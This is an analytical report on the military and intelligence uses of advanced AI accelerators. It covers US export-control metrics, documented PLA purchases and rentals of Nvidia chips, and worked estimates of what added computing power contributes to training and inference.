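# Military and intelligence uses of advanced AI chips, and how much extra computing power adds to them

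## What AI accelerators do and why they are treated as military goods

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind current image recognition and language software. Technology companies buy these chips by the hundred thousand to run chatbots, search engines and coding tools. Armed forces and intelligence services also have uses for them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, largely for military reasons.

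### What the chip computes

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input such as a photograph or a sentence. The procedure consists almost entirely of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. A large model repeats this step billions of times for every word it produces.

An ordinary processor, the CPU in a laptop or server, can do this work, but slowly. Engineers design CPUs to run long chains of varied instructions, where each step may depend on the one before, and they use much of the silicon to manage those instructions. In an accelerator, they give up most of that flexibility to make room for thousands of small multiply-and-add units that work at once on blocks of numbers called matrices. This design would suit a payroll program poorly, but it works very well for a neural network because most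 of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on each other.

Four properties determine what an accelerator is good for:

- **Operations per second.** Chipmakers count one multiply-and-add as two operations and quote a theoretical peak, usually in trillions per second (teraFLOPS, or TOPS for whole-number arithmetic). Real software rarely reaches the peak.
- **Memory capacity and bandwidth.** The parameters sit in memory beside the chip. Capacity sets how large a model fits. Bandwidth is the rate, in gigabytes per second, at which the numbers travel from memory to the arithmetic units.
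- **Links between chips.** The largest models do not fit on one chip, so many chips share the work and constantly exchange partial results. If the links are slow, the arithmetic units stand idle.
- **Numerical precision.** This is the number of bits used for each number. Neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer, which give about three significant digits. Much physics simulation, including the simulation of weapons, needs 64 bits (double precision). Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed and halves the memory required.

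American export law now covers all four. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, opened case-by-case licensing for Nvidia's H200. It requires exporters to report a chip's memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed, along with a combined score for speed and precision.

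### Training and inference

Training is the one-time computation that sets the parameters from data. The software runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and can repeat this over trillions of tokens. A token, roughly a short word, is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Training handles examples in big batches, so each parameter fetched from memory is used for thousands of tokens before the chip fetches it again. Arithmetic speed therefore limits training. The links between chips also limit it, because thousands of chips must combine their results after every batch.

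Inference means running the finished model to get outputs, which takes computing power every time the model is used. It places different demands on the hardware than training does. A language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each token.

A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 100 gigabytes. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 5,000 gigabytes per second needs about 20 milliseconds to read all the parameters once, which it must do for each token, so it can give a single user at most 50 tokens per second. Each token also requires about 100 billion operations. If the chip can perform 300 teraFLOPS, it could finish these in a third of a millisecond, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 98% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the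 output for this user, but doubling the arithmetic speed would barely increase it.

Operators avoid much of this waste by processing many requests together. One pass through the parameters can then serve about 60 users before arithmetic becomes the limit, provided the chip has enough memory to hold all their conversations. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers both figures.

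Arithmetic speed matters again in inference when the input is complete from the start, as with a satellite photograph or a long intercepted document, because the chip can process all of it in parallel. The benefit of more chips can therefore differ between an agency sorting pictures and one drafting reports.

### Chips in data centres and chips in weapons

The chips at issue in the export debate are installed in data centres. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Gregory Allen (2025) said that the largest single cluster had more than 200,000 AI chips as of March 2025 and that leading chips cost $25,000 to $60,000 each. At those prices, 200,000 chips alone would cost $5 billion to $12 billion. Allen, who earlier worked on strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expected clusters to reach a million chips.

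A chip inside a drone or missile has to run on little power, survive heat and vibration, and be cheap enough to lose. Running a model on board the drone or missile itself is called edge computing. The model is small and already trained, often for a single job such as finding vehicles in camera images.

American rules treat the two kinds of chip very differently. The main control on AI chips, as revised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), leaves out chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if they fall below a performance threshold equal to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Another entry on the control list starts at 8 trillion but requires a licence for only a few destinations, such as Iran, Syria and North Korea.

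One public commenter argued that China's military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which US controls would hardly affect. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that some Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips, but called advanced chips critical for the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, and for the supercomputers used to design weapons. The bureau did not distinguish between the chips inside a missile and those used to design it, and the case for controlling data-centre accelerators rests mostly on the design work.

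AI accelerators generally affect the battlefield indirectly. They train models that later run on small chips in the field, run large models for analysts and staff officers, or run simulations. This report examines the claim that a rival's armed forces and intelligence services become materially stronger in these ways when they get more accelerators.

### The October 2022 rule

The official version of the claim is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the regulation that first restricted AI accelerators as a class. In it the agency wrote that China was already using advanced computing for military modernisation, and listed these purposes:

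- faster and more accurate military decision-making, planning and logistics;
- autonomous military systems, including those for radar, signals intelligence, jamming and "cognitive electronic warfare" (jamming and counter-jamming by software that adapts to the enemy's signals);
- calculations for designing and testing weapons, among them nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles;
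- analysis of battlefield effects.

Elsewhere in the text, the agency also cites intelligence collection and analysis, as well as the surveillance of Chinese citizens, which is more a human-rights concern than a military one.

In its October 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security shifted its main concern to chips that can train frontier AI models, meaning the largest and most capable ones. Its list of applications was longer than before and included uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition, battlefield awareness, missile guidance and cyber attacks.

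The most concrete evidence for these lists in the 2022 text concerns supercomputers. China's National University of Defense Technology used American processors and boards to build two machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which US officials believed were "used in nuclear explosive activities". The US government blacklisted the university over them in 2015. That case involves physics simulation, however, and predates the current generation of AI. For military decision-making, planning or electronic warfare, the Bureau of Industry and Security asserted that the use was happening but did not name a system or say how much compute (calculation, measured in operations or chip-hours) it involved. A public regulation would not normally include intelligence findings, so these omissions prove little, but readers cannot tell from the rule how much the chips matter.

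### Total processing performance

Controls on powerful chips need a measure of computing power, and the US measure has changed over time. In 2006, the US government adopted a new formula because the old one no longer distinguished cheap mass-market machines from specialised supercomputers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula gave credit for operations on short, low-precision numbers. The new one counted 64-bit arithmetic, which suited a time when the concern was weapons physics. AI made low-precision arithmetic strategically relevant again, and the 2022 rule went back to counting it.

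That rule applied to a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its links had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, and its operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the bits per operation had to reach 4,800. A manufacturer could therefore keep a chip's processing speed, slow its links and continue selling it. Nvidia did this with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Allen cites Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying that US restrictions forced Chinese firms to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. Allen interprets this as the effect of training on H800s, with their slower links. Officials still concluded that some chips below the thresholds were nearly as good for training as the banned ones.

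In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test. It also tidied up the arithmetic, since exporters had complained that nobody agreed on what counted as an "operation". The resulting measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the convention of counting each step as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the larger input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several precisions, the highest score counts.

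In the regulation's worked example, a chip that does 150 trillion multiply-and-adds per second on 16-bit numbers (300 teraFLOPS on a datasheet) has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, exactly the threshold for the strictest control. A chip that does 300 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP, as does one that does 37.5 trillion on 64-bit numbers, though the 64-bit chip would be far better for physics. The ceiling set in 2026 for chips of the H200's class is a TPP of 21,000, more than four times the threshold.

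A second figure, performance density, stops buyers from assembling the same power out of more, smaller chips. It is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistor designs. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92. A chip of 400 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 6, so it falls under it too.

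TPP doesn't account for memory, so two chips with the same score can differ severalfold in how fast they write text for a user. This flaw was modest when the concern was training, but it matters more now that so much of the value of AI comes from running models. In its 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a separate limit on memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

### Why the rule covers a whole country

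The 2022 licence requirement applied to every buyer in China, from university hospitals to missile institutes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". Older US controls on military customers, by contrast, generally applied when the seller knew that the goods were going to a forbidden user or use.

US officials justified the wider controls by citing military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of breaking down barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and industry. They made this argument in the 2022 text, in the part on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. They wrote that fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for restricted uses, which weakens any control that depends on the seller's knowledge. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same reasoning to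 trade with China in general, saying that the policy had made purely civilian transactions much harder to identify. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

Officials call these controls "focused", which is true of the products they cover, since most chips fall outside them. But the controls apply to nearly all customers in the target country, civilian as well as military. If military users would have received only a small part of a blocked shipment, most of the lost computing power is civilian. The military effect depends on the share that military users would have received, which the rules do not estimate.

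### Useful to a military, or limited by chips

The military uses in the official lists fall into six groups: sorting images, signals and text for intelligence; choosing targets and supporting commanders; drones and other autonomous systems; cyber operations; simulating weapons; and war games. Computing is clearly useful in all six, but more accelerators would not necessarily improve the results.

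Suppose an agency receives 10,000 satellite pictures a day and its existing chips can process them all by early morning. Even if the software is indispensable, more chips would add nothing until the agency had more satellites, or more analysts to act on what the software finds. Satellites and analysts are the bottleneck, the inputs that limit the result once compute is no longer scarce. But if an agency leaves most of its pictures unexamined because it lacks processing power, each extra chip would let it examine more of them.

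Decent evidence suggests that chips have been the bottleneck for Chinese AI companies. Allen quotes a Tencent cloud executive who in May 2025 called limited graphics cards and computing resources the "most severe problem". Allen also quotes Liang's July 2024 remark that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on chip shipments. Both companies need enormous amounts of compute to train large models and serve them to the public, whereas a military unit running a trained vehicle detector on drone footage may need very little.

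## How armed forces get hold of chips and models

An armed force can get computing power for AI by buying accelerators, renting time on someone else's, installing a model that a civilian company has already trained, or paying an AI company to supply and run a complete service. Only the first option gives it data-centre chips of its own, so counting the chips an army owns can badly understate the computing power behind its software.

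China is the best documented case. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publicly advertise many of their smaller purchases, and several groups of researchers and journalists have collected the notices.

### The PLA's published requests

Most of the evidence comes from requests for proposal, notices in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024.

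The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to pick out the AI-related documents from a larger set of procurement documents. A language model then translated each request into English and extracted the project details. The researchers read a large subset themselves and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

The researchers counted a request as AI-related if it supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. This broad definition covers virtual-reality platforms, data-collection systems and factory automation as well as image and language models. The figure of 9,000 therefore gives some indication of how widely the PLA is experimenting, but it is far from a count of AI systems, let alone of chip orders. For this first report, the researchers set aside most of the requests for semiconductors, which they plan to cover later.

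The data have other limits, most of which Probasco and colleagues point out themselves:

- A request is not a delivery. It is good evidence that some unit wanted a thing and expected to pay for it, but the unit may have received no bids, or a product that didn't work.
- Classified purchases are missing entirely, and the most sensitive projects are presumably among them.
- Most budgets are small, with deadlines of three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign of prototyping, and they found no requests for major weapons systems.
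- The PLA uses these notices partly to reach companies that have not worked with it before, so the sample probably leans towards commercial suppliers and away from the big state defence groups.
- Many requests are vague or mix several techniques, so the researchers declined to count them by type of AI or by military task.

The work is also hard to check. The notices are no longer online, and the researchers left out citations to individual documents because the documents are sensitive. They do invite readers to write to them about sources.

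### Buying chips

A military that buys accelerators can cut them off from outside networks, run whatever it likes on them and keep them until they wear out. Buying them is the obvious choice for work on secret data.

The purchase usually goes through a middleman. A unit or institute publishes a notice that names a chip or a level of performance, Chinese resellers bid, and the winner finds the hardware. The sale can happen without Nvidia knowing the customer exists. An outsider may see the notice and sometimes an award with the seller's name and the price, but it is much harder to find out how the reseller got the chips.

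*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026), which draws on continuing work at CSET, reports hundreds of PLA requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, some of it under export control and some not. Buying the hardware outright was the most common way the PLA tried to get American computing power. The largest request in the paper's examples, by number of chips, was for sixteen H100s. A PLA research laboratory made that request in May 2025, more than two years after the United States restricted the chip.

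China's military sought Nvidia chips before the period CSET's data covers. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* describes public tenders from 2019 to 2025 that included requests for Nvidia's A100 and H100 and their Chinese-market versions, the A800 and H800. The military sought these chips both before and after Washington restricted their export. Nvidia replied that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology.

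The newspaper was reporting on a study by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses and so has a commercial interest in showing how much such data can reveal. The company's summary, *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), describes an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and a network of 374 companies, including shell firms and commercial intermediaries. Costello, a former White House cyber official, concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not stop the military from getting advanced American chips.

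The 3,800 are records that WireScreen analysed, not chip sales, and some came from civilian government bodies. The tenders start in 2019, so some were issued before the controls and cannot be cases of evasion.

In the best-documented recent purchase, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian bought just two Nvidia H200 chips, for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The university's procurement record, dated 21 October 2026, names the seller as Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for which Reuters could find no contact details. At roughly $61,500 a chip, the university paid slightly more than the top of the range Allen gave for leading chips in 2025. If the price covered only the chips, the blacklist raised what the university paid but did not prevent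 the purchase.

Northwestern Polytechnical does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities that specialise in defence work. The US Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2001. The department tightened the restrictions in 2019, so it now refuses most licences to supply the university with controlled technology. The case-by-case licensing of H200s that began in January 2026 did not change this policy.

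A contract award that names the seller and price is stronger evidence than a request. Baptista adds that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil the order before they announce the winner. But the university is not a PLA unit, and it bought the two chips for its management school. The case is good evidence that a blacklisted institution can get the hardware, though weak evidence of a military project.

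The same is true of much else that Reuters found. It reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 in which Chinese universities and institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips or rented access to them. Several buyers had close links to the defence industry or military research. Beihang University, another of the Seven Sons, bought four A800s for 489,000 yuan in April. Others, such as Wuhan University of Technology, appear as part of a wider academic market. Every outright purchase for which Reuters gave a price was of six chips or fewer.

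The US government also approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, some of them to firms on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Being on the list does not mean that the PLA uses a company's data centres, and an approved sale may never lead to a shipment. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive said that the company was no longer shipping its licensed data-centre chips to China (Stan, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the third quarter.

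Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security risks of trade with China. In its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, the commission wrote that China was trying to evade export controls to obtain the chips that "underpin its intelligentization drive". Intelligentization is the Chinese military's word for bringing AI into weapons, command and logistics.

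The Commission also judged that Chinese chips still lag behind those of Nvidia and its American rival AMD, and that the resulting gap in computing power is "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". If the controls explain most of a large gap, China must have obtained far fewer chips than it would have bought without them. But even if the country as a whole is short of chips, a military with first claim on the supply could still have all it wanted.

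### Renting computing time

A customer who rents chips logs in to machines that the provider owns and keeps in its own data centre. The customer uploads data and programs, runs the job, downloads the results, and pays by the month or by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). The customer doesn't have to build or power anything, but its data sit on someone else's machines, so renting is poorly suited to secret work unless the provider is under military control.

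Export controls also work less well against renting, because the chip does not move when the customer changes. It may have entered China years earlier, before any restriction, or it may be in a third country.

In July 2024, one PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster. It explicitly required that the supplier "be able to provide NVIDIA V100 or A100 GPU compute resources", according to McFaul and Bresnick. The V100 dates from 2017 and has a total processing performance of about 2,000, well below the 4,800 threshold. The A100, at about 5,000, is just above it.

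The 10 million core-hours the unit wanted probably equal the work of 10 to 20 modern servers running for a year. A core-hour normally means one core of an ordinary processor working for one hour, so 10 million would keep about 1,140 cores busy for a year, and a modern server has roughly 64 to 128 cores. If the unit instead counted each accelerator as one core, which is less usual, it wanted the equivalent of 1,140 accelerators for a year, a serious installation. Under the usual reading, the amount of accelerator time it wanted is unknown, because the quoted condition doesn't specify one.

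Northwestern Polytechnical's rental contracts are easier to interpret. Baptista found five of them from 2026:

- In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, at 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, for servers with eight H200s each. The school wanted them for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.
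- The university also rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s.
- In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for a service with at least 24 A100s, to run engineering simulations.

If each of the January contracts covered a single server, the cybersecurity school paid about 10.8 yuan, or $1.50, per chip-hour. A supplier offered H800s to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences at a similar price, 10 yuan, so the assumption looks right. Eight H200s would cost about 3.5 million yuan at the price the management school paid in October. The cybersecurity school rented eight for seven months for an eighth of that. Renting is far cheaper than buying for a team that needs chips only for a short period of training, and a ban on selling chips to the university does not stop it from renting them if Chinese companies already own them.

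The US licensing rules of January 2026 require safeguards against remote use by military and blacklisted customers, but only for chips exported under that policy, not for those already in China or smuggled in. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* recommends a law that would let the Bureau of Industry and Security restrict cloud access as it restricts exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access, after Chinese firms had used Nvidia chips remotely in places such as Malaysia, as Stan reported.

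The Malaysian cases concern Chinese firms in general. The records of the contracts that Reuters found contain little about where the servers were or where their chips came from. Outsiders can often learn the type of chip, the price and the stated purpose of a rental, which is more than they can learn about most purchases, but they cannot see what the customer actually ran.

### Adopting models that civilian firms trained

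Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable chips. Several of China's leading AI companies release their models this way. A PLA unit or its contractor can copy the files to its own servers, perhaps fine-tune the model on military documents, and use it without further contact with the developer.

The military receives a model that has already been trained. The developer has paid for the thousands of chips and months of computing that training took, so the military needs only enough hardware to run the model. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sixteen H100s, the number that the PLA laboratory requested in 2025, could hold eight copies. The laboratory planned to work with open-weight models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, so its request was ample for running them,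 though far smaller than what their developers needed for training.

Downloading a model leaves no public trace, so outsiders learn of it only when a military unit publicly requests a system built around a named model. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has repeatedly published such requests. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and others, for work ranging from translation to cyber operations.

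They use these requests to argue for controlling chip sales to civilian companies. As far as they know, China's best models are developed by commercial laboratories, not the government. The PLA uses those models, and DeepSeek trained its own on American-designed chips. Anything that slows the laboratories should therefore slow the PLA too. On this view, it hardly matters whether a shipment goes to a military buyer, because the military can later use the resulting models at almost no cost.

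The reasoning is sound within limits, and it concerns much more computing power than the small purchases involve. Its strength depends on how much the models rely on American chips, and that reliance may be declining. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, reportedly trains on Huawei's chips. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), DeepSeek has purportedly relied on chips from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and Cambricon.

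Chinese developers have also used American models through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. If that is right, some of the quality of the Chinese models the PLA uses comes from computing done in American data centres, and limiting chip sales to China would not remove that benefit.

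*Two Loops* (2026), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission paper mainly about Chinese industry, argues that open models also reduce the computing power needed to put AI to use, so China depends less on the newest hardware for deployment. The same would apply to a military headquarters that runs a downloaded model. Chip controls might delay the next model it adopts, but it could keep using the one it has.

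### Contracting with AI companies

The US military relies heavily on contracts with commercial AI firms, including the makers of frontier models. These contracts can provide access to a model, the chips it runs on, updates, and engineers who connect it to military data. They can also cover models that their developers do not release for download.

Here the supplier may own all the accelerators. A contract announcement typically gives the company's name, a broad purpose and a maximum value. The military may spend far less than the maximum, and that figure doesn't show how many chips serve military users on a given day. In this respect, the American military's use of computing power is no easier to measure than the PLA's, even though its contracts are more public.

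PLA units advertise openly for bids, offering modest sums to companies they have never dealt with. Probasco and colleagues explain that China's state defence groups have struggled to develop the technology the PLA wants, so it is turning to commercial suppliers. This does not fit well with the common claim that China's military can obtain technology more easily than its US counterpart. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* says that China can set its technology companies to work for the military tomorrow, while the United States "has to pass a bill first", but an army that could simply requisition the work would have less need to ask for bids.

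The PLA often combines these routes. A unit may hire a contractor to install a free model on servers that the unit buys or rents from someone else. The notice for such a project might mention only the finished system, so a search for chip names would miss it.

### Requests for Chinese technology

Many of the PLA's notices require domestic technology, as McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge, although this complicates their case. The requirement follows national policy. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that Xi Jinping, at a Politburo session in April 2025, called for an AI ecosystem that was "independent and controllable" in both hardware and software. Beijing has since issued guidance to limit Chinese AI laboratories' use of foreign chips.

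A "domestic" label in a procurement notice is not always reliable. Costello found that procurement records frequently hid American accelerators inside servers described as Chinese. A notice that seems to show the PLA moving away from American hardware may therefore be for a purchase of Nvidia chips.

Software probably explains some of the PLA's continued demand for American chips. Researchers have written much of their AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to a Huawei chip takes time and skilled staff. A unit with working code and a six-month deadline has good reason to request the chip that the code already runs on, even an old one like the V100 and even if national policy favors Chinese chips. That would make the demand real but temporary. CSET has not published the share of requests that require Chinese technology or how that share has changed each year, and without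 those figures it is hard to tell whether the PLA is switching or only saying that it will.

### How much hardware is on record

It is safe to conclude that PLA units want American accelerators and that institutions that do military research have obtained some. The documented quantities are small. Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts for 2026 total at least 58 chips, 56 of them rented.

If the "hundreds" of published requests for American hardware were 500, and each was for sixteen chips, as in the laboratory's request of May 2025, they would total 8,000 chips. Both numbers are guesses, and sixteen is probably too high because most of the budgets are small. Even so, 8,000 is less than 1% of the nearly 900,000 chips that the US government approved for sale to China in six months. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that Reuters has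 found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that use restricted Nvidia chips. On any of these figures, most of the computing power in China is outside the military's published purchases.

The true military total could be far higher than 8,000. A single classified order could exceed all the public requests combined, and a state-owned data centre could reserve capacity for the PLA without a tender. The total could also be lower, since some requests must have failed. Nobody has publicly traced a chip from an award notice to a working military system, so it is unknown whether the laboratory's sixteen H100s arrived, or whether its work with them improved a weapon or changed a commander's decision.

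## How to measure what extra compute adds

The useful measure of extra compute is marginal capability, which is how much adding a specific amount of compute improves performance on a specific military task, with everything else unchanged. A chip count measures only an input, not the results an armed force cares about, such as pictures examined, targets found in time, and weapon designs that work.

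Extra compute can improve results in three ways:

- by training a better model;
- by letting a finished model put more effort into one problem;
- by handling more problems at once, which engineers call throughput.

A chip can do any of these jobs, but not all at once, and extra computing power improves some more than others. An estimate for any military use therefore has to start with what the new chips would do. It also has to include how many operations the job takes, how fast results improve with more operations, and what bottleneck would end the improvement.

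### What training and inference cost

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived two rules of thumb for the operations a language model needs. In the form that engineers use today, they are:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens read or written

The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each parameter takes part in as a token passes through the network. Training includes this forward pass and a backward pass, in which the software works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6.

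Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. DeepSeek (2024) reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token. The number of operations depends on the 37 billion active parameters, both in training and in use, but the chips still need enough memory to hold all 671 billion.

Both rules leave out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this work equals the rest of the computation when the number of tokens is 12 times the network's internal width. Models with 70 billion parameters typically have a width of about 8,000, so they reach that point at nearly 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. The rules are good enough for ordinary reports and messages.

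DeepSeek published enough detail to test the training rule. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. If the peak speed of its H800s was about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, they ran at about a third of it. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is roughly double. Some observers have doubted the company's figures, and this calculation can't confirm them, but it does show that they are physically plausible.

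### What sixteen H100s can do

The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 makes a convenient example.

DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours for all stages of V3's training. Sixteen H100s would take 174,250 hours, or about 20 years, to provide the same number. This assumes that an hour on an H100 equals an hour on an H800, whose links are slower, and that the chips run day and night without a failure. It also assumes that sixteen chips work as efficiently as the 2,048 in DeepSeek's cluster, which could finish the training in about 57 days. In practice sixteen would do much worse, because training software normally keeps ten or more bytes in memory for each parameter. V3 would therefore need at least 6,700 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The 2.788 million hours also exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and trial runs.

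Adapting a finished model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. DeepSeek's last stage, in which it tuned V3 to follow instructions and reason better, took only 5,000 chip-hours. Sixteen chips could do that in 13 days, although DeepSeek also used another of its models in this stage, which it had to train separately. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of military text would take sixteen H100s about a day at the speed DeepSeek achieved.

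For inference, suppose that the laboratory runs a 70-billion-parameter model under these conditions:

- Each H100 has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second.
- The chips average 10% of that peak. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses 15% in a hypothetical question about a model of this size on eight H100s, so 10% is a little more cautious, but neither figure is a measurement.
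- All 70 billion parameters are active for every token.
- The texts are short, and enough of them are always waiting to keep the chips busy for 24 hours a day.

The sixteen chips then perform 1,600 trillion useful operations per second. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the laboratory can process about 11,400 tokens per second, or just under a billion a day. If each report is 2,000 tokens long and its summary is 200, that is about 450,000 reports a day. Between 6,000 and 8,000 people would each have to read for eight hours to cover the same amount of text.

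The answer is proportional to the 10%, which depends heavily on how the laboratory uses the model. If each of the eight copies that fit on the chips wrote for only one person at a time, memory bandwidth would limit their speed. At an assumed 3,350 gigabytes per second for each chip, the eight copies together would write about 33 million tokens a day, a thirtieth of the previous figure.

Without knowing what a military laboratory will do with sixteen H100s, an analyst cannot say whether the purchase is important.

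### Returns from a better model

Kaplan and colleagues also measured how language models improve as training compute grows. They used a score called loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so doubling the compute cut the loss by about 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 11%. This pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, but each further improvement took far more compute than the last.

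It held only when the model and its training data grew together. By Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. A company training on the public web could usually find more text in 2020. A navy with a fixed archive of submarine recordings can't order another five archives, and extra chips will do less for its model. (The experiments used web text, so the exact ratio may not carry over to sonar.)

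Nobody fights a war to reduce loss, so the more relevant measure is the share of tasks a model completes. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) relates that share to training compute with this formula:

−log(success rate) = E + C₀ / C^α

C is the training compute. E, C₀ and α are constants that depend on the benchmark and on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero but E remains, so more training compute cannot raise the success rate above a ceiling set by E.

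In an example with invented numbers, E is 0.1 and the last term starts at 1, so the model solves 33% of the problems. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that term, the success rate rises to 55%, then 70%, then 80%, with a ceiling of 90%. The first increase adds 22 points, while the third adds 10 and takes a hundred times as much extra compute.

The industry's recent history looks similar. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates by the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The group's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Compute has grown by a constant factor while the index has gained a constant number of points, as would happen if returns to compute were logarithmic. Not all 14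 points are due to compute, though, because training methods improved in the same years.

Training methods can matter as much as chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours to train and performed no better. Our sixteen chips would need 220 years to train the Llama model. Because the same number of chip-hours can produce models of very different quality, an estimate of what a shipment could train has to assume a level of skill as well as a number of chips.

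### Returns from more effort on one problem

A trained model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or it can make many attempts and somebody can pick the best one. Both methods use more inference compute per task without changing the model's parameters.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which benchmark scores rose with the logarithm of inference compute, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of points until scores neared the maximum. The paper's own price data suggest that the gain depends on the kind of task. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, about half of the progress over time coincided with higher spending per run. The share was much smaller on tests of mathematics and software engineering. Researchers have also measured the returns to inference compute in cyber tasks.

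Simple probability gives the same flattening curve for repeated attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 65%. It rises to 88% with twenty tries and 98.5% with forty. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain is usually smaller.

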